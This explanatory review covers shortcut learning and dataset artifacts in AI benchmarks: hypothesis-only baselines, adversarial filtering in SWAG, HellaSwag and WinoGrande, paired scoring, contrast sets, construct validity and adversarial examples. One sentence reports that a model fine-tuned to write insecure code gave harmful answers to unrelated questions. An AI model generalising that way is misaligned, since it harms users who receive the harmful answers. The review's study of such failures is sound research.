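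### Fine-tuning today's models

Developers now often fine-tune large language models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. If a shortcut works in those examples, most of the older explanation still applies.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents, which are models that can use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The agents learned by trial and error on factual questions, where searching helped, and mathematics problems, where it did not. During training, some of the factual questions contained an irrelevant tag that looked like a web index number. When the researchers later added the tag to mathematics problems, unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points on GSM8K and 19.9 points on a harder set. In a matching experiment, they trained agents with code-related tags in the mathematics problems, but adding those tags to factual questions raised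 the use of code by at most 3.8 points. The tags predicted the type of question equally well in both experiments, so predictivity can't explain the difference.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, got more mixed results with Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted patterns in the training data, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answer, and compared models trained with the pattern in 10% of the examples to models trained with it in 90%. Accuracy was often lower with 90%, but sometimes it was the same or higher. The larger models may have been more robust, but the evidence was inconclusive. Because the 10% data also contained the pattern, the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of adding it.

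Size alone does not guarantee improvement. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that enlarging models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not reduce the harm that misleading correlations did to their recall of facts, though both sizes are small by current standards. The result is compatible with that of Tu and colleagues, whose larger models still needed exceptions in the data to learn from.

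Fine-tuning can also strengthen a much broader trait than intended. Earlier researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets this as shortcut learning, in which the model learns to rely on a hidden factor correlated with the task in the training data.

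### Models not trained on the benchmark

A model given only a written instruction has less opportunity to learn a benchmark's artifacts. The instruction can also help show which rule is intended. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) makes this point about small training sets, where the examples may fit both the intended rule and a misleading one, but a sentence can state the difference.

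Such models can still use the old cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from language-inference examples and gave them to eight large language models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 · (score without nouns − chance) / (original score − chance)

The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of one model kept 68% and 70%. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept similar shares on both datasets (43% and 38%), although its results come from only 400 examples of each task.

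The models might simply have memorised MultiNLI. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new examples from text published after 1 September 2026. Some followed MultiNLI's instructions, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style examples (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the order reversed for all seven models tested. Memorisation can't explain this pattern in new examples. (Other language models wrote the hypotheses, and the two styles also differed in length.)

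With the sentences intact, the models correctly classified 93% to 98% of the new examples that lacked the usual cues, so they could do the task without those cues. Removing the nouns may encourage the models to use cues, because anyone who has to guess from a damaged sentence might reasonably take "never" as a sign of contradiction. The experiment therefore shows that the models can use these cues, but not how often they use them when given the whole sentence.

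Other studies find shortcuts in complete inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that accept pictures and text on 124 misleading patterns, and found that even leading models often relied on these patterns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and do worse when a familiar structure appears with a new subject. This explanation is speculative for GPT-4o, because the researchers could not confirm its training data.

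Reasoning step by step does not necessarily prevent shortcuts either. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models trained on artificial arithmetic problems skipped steps more often when certain numbers in the problem were clues to the answer.

The variation between training runs is much harder to study in today's largest models. D'Amour and colleagues found that the random start of pretraining affected which shortcuts BERT used, but they were able to pretrain it five times. Someone with only one finished model can test which cues it uses, but not whether another run of the same training would have produced a model that uses different cues.

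## Attempts to remove artifacts and what they left behind

Some repairs target a known cue. Goyal and colleagues gave many VQA questions a second picture with a different answer, and Geirhos and colleagues restyled ImageNet's images so that texture no longer indicated the label. Other methods try to remove cues that nobody has identified, or to stop people from writing such cues into the data.

### Filtering out predictable examples

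Adversarial filtering uses a model to find examples that are too easy to predict, and then removes or replaces them. One version, AFLite, removes them. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI, ImageNet and other datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a small sample of the dataset, then discard the sample.
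2. Use the trained model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. These lists stay the same from here on.
3. Choose some of the examples at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict their labels from the lists, and have it label the other examples. Do this many times with different random choices.
4. Score each example by how often the classifiers that had not trained on it got it right: score = correct predictions / all predictions.
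5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores are above a threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with the examples that are left. Stop when few of them pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *WinoGrande* for a set of commonsense questions. In each round, they trained 64 classifiers and scored each example by the share of classifiers tested on it that labelled it correctly. They then removed up to 500 examples that scored at least 0.75. An example that 45 out of 50 classifiers got right scored 0.9, so it could be removed.

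Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and filtered its development set the same way. The table gives accuracies in percent. The middle column is for models trained on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs.

| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
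| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Less training data explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point fall. Le Bras and colleagues treat the filtered score as a more accurate estimate of what the model can do. But AFLite keeps the examples that were hard for classifiers to label from RoBERTa's own features, and removing a model's easiest examples would lower its score even on a test without artifacts. The hypothesis-only result is better evidence that the filter removed artifacts, though 48.5% accuracy is well above the third that guessing would give if the filtered labels are still balanced.

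People's accuracy also fell, by about ten points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for good reasons. It might also keep mislabelled examples, since classifiers tend to get those wrong. In a test on artificial data, however, it removed most of the examples whose labels the researchers had flipped.

The result also depends on the model that does the filtering. When the features came from ESIM, an older network, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the filtered data instead of 62.6%.

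Filtered data was more useful for training. On the HANS pairs for which the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa scored 46% after training on 182,000 filtered SNLI pairs, 28% after training on all 550,000, and 20% after training on 182,000 random ones. The benefit was smaller for images. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, a network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the whole dataset.

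### SWAG and HellaSwag

An earlier form of adversarial filtering replaces wrong answers instead of removing whole examples. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used it to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives the start of a caption, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She...", and four possible endings. The right ending comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 candidates for each question's wrong endings.

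To build SWAG, a multiple-choice test of commonsense inference, researchers repeatedly trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of the questions. The classifiers used features of style, such as length and common words. In the other 20%, the researchers replaced wrong endings that the classifiers recognised with ones that fooled them. Over these rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings. People got 88% of the finished questions right, and the best model got 59%.

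BERT reached 86.7% on SWAG within months of the benchmark's release. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words in each ending. It had evidently learned to recognise machine-written text. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap between scores on the full questions (80.9%) and on the endings alone (70.0%).

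A stronger filter alone would not have removed the artifacts from SWAG. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%, because even the best of those endings were recognisably artificial. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

They therefore built HellaSwag with GPT as the writer and BERT as the filter, and added passages from the how-to website WikiHow. Crowd workers replaced wrong endings that seemed realistic. People got 95.6% of the 70,000 questions right, and BERT got 47.3%. The researchers estimated that reaching human accuracy would take one graphics processor a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, if algorithms and hardware did not improve. Both improved, and a model scored 93% within a year or two, according to Schwartz and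 Stanovsky's *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022).

HellaSwag's endings still contain cues. For example, one wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context or replaced it with filler text, and about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. By their figures, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 84% with the context and 62% without it, so the endings alone were enough for it to answer most questions.

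Chizhov and colleagues also had a language model look for errors in the answer options. It found grammar mistakes or typos in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions. These figures exaggerate the difference, because each question has three wrong endings. If 24.1% of wrong endings had errors too, and the errors were independent, about 56% of the questions would have at least one wrong ending with an error.

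### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern designed the Winograd Schema Challenge to prevent such cues, and proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. One question is what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". A program that always chose the trophy would therefore get only one of the two sentences right. Experts wrote the 273 sentences, mostly in pairs like this, and tried to avoid words with an obvious link to one of the answers.

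The Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, was meant to exclude sentences that could be solved by word association, but Trichelair and colleagues judged that 37 of its sentences (13.5%) could be. In one, a map will show a building because "it" is famous, and people call buildings famous more often than they call maps famous. The best version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, got 91.9% of these sentences right but only 65.7% of the others. The researchers also swapped the two candidates in 131 sentences where this reversed the answer, for example by changing which of Janie and Emma passes the ball to the other. GPT-2's accuracy on these sentences fell from 67.9% to 61.8%.

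To make a larger and harder version, Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowd workers write about 38,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair had to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article, which made the subjects more varied. Other workers checked the questions, and AFLite reduced the roughly 47,000 that remained after the initial sample to 12,282. One pair it removed described a monkey that played with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A program can answer by matching the positive word with the toy the monkey liked. This pattern is hard to find by counting words because it depends on the relation between two parts of the sentence.

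On the filtered test, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. RoBERTa had trained on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had filtered out. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on only the 9,248 training questions that passed the filter, it did no better than chance. With 10,234 questions from the larger, mostly unfiltered set, it scored 74.7%. Filtering had removed most of what the model could learn from, whether that was misleading cues or useful knowledge.

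The automatic filtering meant to remove cues also weakened the protection that the original paired design provided, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. The higher figure fits the development set, where only 568 of the 1,267 questions are in complete pairs.

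### Scoring both sentences together

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. For a group of similar examples, the score is that of the worst answer:

group score = min(score₁, score₂, ...)

When two-choice questions are scored in pairs and both answers must be right, guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The table shows results in percent for a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. For the last row, Elazar and colleagues removed both candidate answers from the sentence, leaving text such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large."

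| | Winograd, single | Winograd, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 58.5 |
| Candidates removed from the sentence | 60.7 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 31.1 |

Scores inevitably fall somewhat under the stricter rule, so the drop of ten to thirteen points in the top row doesn't measure reliance on cues. The model got 244 of 272 Winograd sentences right and 108 of 136 pairs, so it got exactly one sentence wrong in each of the 28 failed pairs. In those pairs, it chose the same candidate both times and missed the effect of the changed word.

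The last row suggests that WinoGrande contained fewer cues than the original challenge, but still had some. Questions without a partner were also easier. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole WinoGrande development set and 71.5% on the complete pairs, which implies about 84% on the rest.

Elazar and colleagues also tested language models without any training on WinoGrande, by having them fill in the changed word. The best model got both sentences right in 20.8% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that earlier progress came mostly from training on similar questions. However, a model that picks the same word in both sentences gets no pairs right, so a score below 25% doesn't mean the model is less capable than one that guesses at random.

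Later models did much better on single questions. The table combines scores at release with later ones that Schwartz and Stanovsky collected, in percent.

| Benchmark | Best model at release | Later model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59 | 86 | 88 |
| HellaSwag | 47 | 93 | 96 |
| WinoGrande | 79 | 90 | 94 |

The later models in this table had trained on each benchmark's own data. GPT-4, which was given only a few examples, is listed at 87.5% on WinoGrande in *WinoWhat* (2025). Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which stronger models find subtler cues and benchmark makers respond with stronger filters. Scores alone can't show how much of each rise came from using cues and how much from better common sense.

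### Writing against a live model

Researchers can also test examples against a model as people write them. A worker writes an example, sees the model's answer at once, and tries again if the model was right. Researchers keep the examples the model gets wrong, train a better model, and begin another round. Facebook researchers collected Adversarial NLI (ANLI) in three such rounds. In September 2020 the company launched Dynabench, a platform that applied the method to four language tasks. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives the example of a restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and says it "stinks" that the writer can't return soon. A model that relies on words such as "die" and "stinks" may label this favourable review negative.

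ANLI was hard for the models of its time, and GPT-3 did no better than chance. When Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round of ANLI, it scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1%. ANLI also seems to contain fewer of the usual cues than MultiNLI, judging by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results for sentences without nouns.

Meta AI says that such a process cannot saturate, because people can always look for new weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a developer could do well under it by building a model that makes different mistakes instead of fewer. Suppose two models each get 90% of ordinary examples right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's mistakes, the first model scores 0% and the second about 90%, although neither is better. Bowman and Dahl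 apply the same criticism to filters such as AFLite.

Their other objection is that building a test from a model's failures leaves out whatever the model already does well. If the model handles negation, the test may contain little negation and so would not penalise a later model that has lost this skill. They would prefer ordinary test sets with better questions, more careful labels and enough examples to detect small improvements. They see a use for occasional competitions in which people try to fool several models and researchers compare how hard each is to fool. This would avoid favouring a model just because it was not the original target.

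### Small edits that change the answer

The Winograd pairs are an early case of a more general method, in which a person edits an example just enough to change its label. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues called the edited examples counterfactual data, and Matt Gardner and colleagues called small groups of them contrast sets. If a cue stays the same when the label changes, a model that relies on the cue gets at least one version wrong. Niven and Kao's negated claims worked this way too.

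Edited data can have artifacts of its own. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show that whether it does depends partly on how often the edits change the label. Suppose 100 film reviews contain the word "family", and 80 of them are positive. If editors keep the word but reverse the sentiment of every review, 80 are now negative, and the word predicts the label as well as before. If they reverse a random half, about 50 are positive and 50 negative, so the word no longer helps predict the label.

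In one set of edited film reviews, nearly every edit had changed the label, and individual words predicted the labels about as well as in the originals. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the label had changed in about 43% of the cases where a typical word appeared, and few words were still significant clues. The advice to mix edits that change the label with edits that keep it applies to edited examples used on their own. Keeping the originals alongside versions with every label reversed also balances a word that the editors leave alone. For example, a word found in 100 original reviews would then appear in 100 positive and 100 negative ones.

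The method's mathematical result also assumes that changes to different words are independent, which Gardner and colleagues say is unrealistic for language. They cite Huang, Liu and Bowman, who found that models trained on SNLI with added counterfactual examples generalised no better than models trained on ordinary data.

### Training around the cues

Debiased training leaves the dataset as it is and changes how a model learns from it. Researchers often train a deliberately limited model on the cues first, then combine it with the main model during training so that the main model has less reason to learn the same cues. Mathew used a simpler version that gives each SNLI pair a weight based on c, the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label:

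weight = 1 / (c^1.5 + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A pair with c = 0.4 gets about 3.4 times the weight of one with c = 0.9. But the weight also falls when the cue and the meaning agree. "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts "A person is sleeping", but the pair gets less weight because the word "nobody" suggests the answer. Most methods of this kind also require researchers to know which cues to target.

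### Should single words predict the label?

All these methods raise the question of what a clean dataset would look like. Gardner and colleagues propose a strict standard for tasks that require language understanding. No single feature, such as the presence of a word, should provide any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. The condition rules out even "amazing" as a clue that a film review is positive, because the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a person who understands English reads the rest. They accept that the clue is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but their standard is for tests of whether a machine understands how language expresses an opinion.

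They also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a word is equally common with two labels, but writers reject a share r of the examples that pair it with the second label. For every example kept with the first label, 1 − r are kept with the second, so the first label's share becomes:

p = 1 / (2 − r)

If writers reject one in five, p is 0.56. A dataset ten times as large has the same imbalance and gives a model more examples to learn it from.

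To detect such imbalances, they use a standard significance test. If a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences have a particular label, then:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p₀ is the share expected without any imbalance, which is 1/3 for three balanced labels. For a word that occurs 1,000 times, half of them with one label:

z = (0.500 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000) = 0.167 / 0.0149 ≈ 11.2

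SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some would look unbalanced by chance. After a strict correction for this, a word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact. The word in the example easily passes. A word with the same 50% share that occurs only 50 times has a z of 2.5 and does not pass, while a word that occurs 10,000 times passes with a share of only 36%.

The test therefore finds common words with a slight imbalance, which a ranking by PMI tends to miss. For neutral pairs in SNLI, the words with the highest z were "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to the caption. A statistically significant imbalance can still have little effect on a model, so Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the probability it assigned to entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label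 than for the 50 least tied. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing single words is not enough, and that balancing everything would leave nothing to learn. Their example is a training set of four short reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues. But a model could memorise the pairs of words, and would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the makers would have to balance the pairs as well, by adding "very good" with a negative label and each of the other three with its opposite label. The data would then contain no information about the labels. For longer texts there may be a level of balancing that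 removes the misleading cues and leaves the useful ones, but Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone could find it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that full balancing would be undesirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out, for instance that someone who gets a gift is happy. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand much less. They would rather give models more context, let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and stop training them on large datasets made for one task.

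This objection is strongest for training data. Balancing a test set doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and a test with as many disappointing gifts as welcome ones can show whether the model uses the context. But its score would not measure how often the model is right about ordinary text, in which most gifts are welcome. The two sides partly agree, since Gardner and colleagues accept that simple cues are useful in practice, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some bad ones.

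### Repairs in recent work

Several of these methods were in use in 2025 and 2026. Brown and colleagues filtered VSI-Bench, Wang and colleagues edited the options of medical questions, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new inference examples without the best-known cues. Chizhov and colleagues released BenCheck, a program that automatically checks for problems such as uneven answer lengths and questions that models can answer without the context. They also describe BenchMarker, a 2026 tool that uses a language model to inspect multiple-choice questions.

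Developers also still use the older tests. The technical reports for Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, two families of open models, include HellaSwag scores.

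## The different ways a benchmark and its concept come apart

Filtering examples and adding second pictures change a benchmark's data. Such repairs help when the data let a model score well without the intended ability. But a score can also mislead when the data are sound, for instance because people now claim more for it than they once did. Drift can come about in four ways, which differ in what changed after the benchmark's release:

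| What changed | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the gap was there from the start | SNLI | Train a partial-input baseline on the original data |
| The models | GSM8K | Test them on new questions of the same kind |
| The claim | SuperGLUE | Compare what people said about the score over time |
| The concept, unless people never agreed on it | Question answering after SQuAD | Ask researchers what they mean by the task |

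SNLI was flawed from its release. The crowd workers had used words like "nobody" and "sleeping" in the contradictions they wrote, and anyone could have found the flaw right away by training a model on the hypotheses alone.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, became less informative because the models changed. Text collected from the internet can include test questions, and a model trained on it may recall an answer instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, and they think this contamination is the likely reason. New problems can also be harder, though, so the comparison needs questions of matched difficulty. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that can occur without leaked questions. If many researchers keep whichever methods score best on one test, the methods that remain will suit that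 test in particular. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites evidence that such selection distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots.

People made broader claims about SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, without any change to the tests. Four of them are about answering questions, two about inference, one about the meaning of a word in context and one about which expressions refer to the same thing. According to Raji and colleagues, the makers of its predecessor, GLUE, chose their tasks by collecting 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropping some for practical reasons such as licensing problems or complex formats. SuperGLUE's makers presented it as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding, which was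 already broader than what the eight tests covered. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". That announcement extended the claim from language to general AI, which no change in the data could have prevented.

The meaning of a concept can also change to match its benchmark. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) suggest that SQuAD changed what researchers meant by question answering, from finding information in an open-ended search to answering questions about a given passage. Such a change closes the gap between the benchmark and the concept without any improvement in the models. The paper offers no before-and-after survey to support this suggestion.

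Survey evidence suggests that people never agreed on what natural language inference is. One survey asked 46 people who work on language technology, most of them academics, to rate how clear and consistent the definitions of eight tasks were on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings for language inference ranged from 2 to 6. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) describes an old dispute over whether the task concerns only the meaning of the sentences or whatever a person would readily infer from them. "Some students came" is logically compatible with all of them coming, but most listeners would conclude that some stayed away. Two researchers who take different sides in this dispute will disagree about whether a dataset is valid, even if its makers did exactly what they set out to do.

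### The argument from a score to an ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of a conclusion that someone draws from a score, rather than of the test itself. The same score can then support one conclusion and fail to support another. They write the argument as:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Following a procedure from educational testing, a researcher first states the conclusion precisely and lists assumptions that would make it follow from the measured performance of a set of models. The researcher then collects evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

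For SNLI, the measurement could be that RoBERTa labelled 91% of the test pairs correctly, as it did for Srikanth and Rudinger. The conclusion would be that RoBERTa can infer what one sentence implies about another. To get from one to the other, someone would have to assume at least the following:

| Assumption | Evidence that attacks it |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa would score about the same on new pairs from the same source | Repeated use of the test set, or test pairs in the training data |
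| Each pair has one right label, and the dataset has it | Lasting disagreement between careful readers |
| No model can score this high without working out how the sentences are related | Hypothesis-only baselines and cues such as word overlap |
| Pairs of photo captions represent inference in general | Poor results on other kinds of sentence |
| Readers of the conclusion mean the same by "infer" as SNLI's makers did | The survey by Subramonian and colleagues |

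A hypothesis-only baseline weakens the third assumption but does not refute it. Srikanth and Rudinger's baseline shows that a model can score 70% without the premise, but not that it can score 91%. The other 21 points may come from inference or from a cue that needs both sentences.

HANS attacks the conclusion directly. A model that thinks "The doctor paid the actor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor" has failed to infer something simple. If the argument is valid and the measurement correct, then a false conclusion means that at least one assumption is false, but the failure doesn't reveal which one. McCoy and colleagues had to look for it separately, by examining and changing the training data. (Their models had trained on MultiNLI, so their result counts against the same argument for that dataset.)

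The conclusion can still be true if an assumption is false. RoBERTa might be good at inference even if its SNLI score is poor evidence of this. The more modest conclusion that RoBERTa would agree with the stored labels on about 91% of new caption pairs requires only the first assumption.

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dog breeds, which gives dogs far more weight than they have in image classification generally. They also cite an estimate that about a fifth of the pictures have several plausible labels, although only one counts as right. To compensate, the ImageNet competition let a model give five answers. A model shown a miniature schnauzer therefore got full marks for "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan", but none for naming two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, even if the dog was sitting in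 a street. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support a narrow claim about which models are better, but not claims about error rates in image classification generally.

### How often benchmark makers supply the argument

Bean and colleagues' review gives some idea of how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide such support. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 conference papers for mentions of benchmarks and language models, and found 2,189 matches. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts examined those and kept 445.

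| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measured | 78.2% |
| Gave any evidence that it was a valid measure | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522), since nearly half of the definitions were contested. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers in which researchers only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Assigning papers to categories also required judgement, and when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review covers leading academic conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer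 review.

Researchers can also check what a benchmark measures by comparing it with other benchmarks. Two tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks of "knowledge" about as much as they agreed with each other. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, having the same answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same thing.

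One example is BBQ, a test of social bias whose scores may also reflect reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The average correlation between model rankings by accuracy on BBQ and rankings on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than that with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

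The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is weaker evidence than it seems, because the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters and larger models tend to do better at most things. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among children of all ages because both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Kearns analysed a different collection of scores and found that the main "capability" extracted by a standard statistical method seemed mostly to reflect model size. The same effect might explain the BBQ result, but a bias test that mainly tracks general ability would still be a poor test of bias.

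### Whether the procedure could define the concept

The argument about SNLI needs assumptions because "can infer" means more than "scores well on SNLI". The physicist Percy Bridgman would have objected to that distinction. In 1927 he wrote that by any concept we mean "nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, called operationalism, the length of a table is just the reading from a ruler laid along it. Operationalism became popular among psychologists who wanted to avoid talking about private mental states, and some defined intelligence as performance on an intelligence test.

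If SNLI's procedure defined inference in this way, the hypothesis-only result would not be a problem. A model that scored 69% without reading the premises would be fairly good at inference, or at some other ability defined by the test without premises. HANS is a different procedure, so it would measure a different concept, and BERT would be good at MultiNLI inference and bad at HANS inference without contradiction. There would also be no shortcuts, because a shortcut is something that stops working under changed conditions where the ability would still work, and the word makes sense only if people can recognise the ability outside the test.

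An operationalist who defines inference as success on SNLI, HANS and the premise-swapping tests together still has to explain why HANS belongs in the set and a spelling test does not. McCoy and colleagues chose the HANS sentences because they already knew what follows from a passive sentence and what doesn't. They knew this from understanding English, not from any benchmark.

Bridgman soon retreated from his first, extreme statement of operationalism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that it "cannot be taken literally" (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*). PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, describes operationalism as widely rejected. A looser version is common in AI research, where, according to Kearns, most researchers report scores as if they were capabilities. This is practical because two laboratories can compare scores without first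 agreeing on what inference is.

### Predictive cues that people cannot see

A more serious objection accepts that the concept goes beyond the test, but asks why people should decide which cues belong to it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, raised it with a study of adversarial examples. These are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Earlier researchers had mostly regarded them as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the tiny changes carried real information about the objects:

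1. They took the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and assigned each a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. They changed each picture imperceptibly until a trained network gave it the new label.
3. They trained a new network on the changed pictures with their new labels. To a person, the labels looked wrong.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, unchanged photographs with the true labels.

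They repeated this with a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed pictures, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed pictures, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

For the last row, suppose the rule turns every "dog" label into "cat". A network that learned from what people can see would label real dogs as cats and get almost nothing right. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must therefore have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned also worked on real photographs.

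Ilyas and colleagues express the idea with two definitions. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of some feature of the picture x. The feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it is still useful after the worst small change δ that an opponent could make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the label. People also want its predictions to be robust, because they think two pictures that look the same should get the same label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon.

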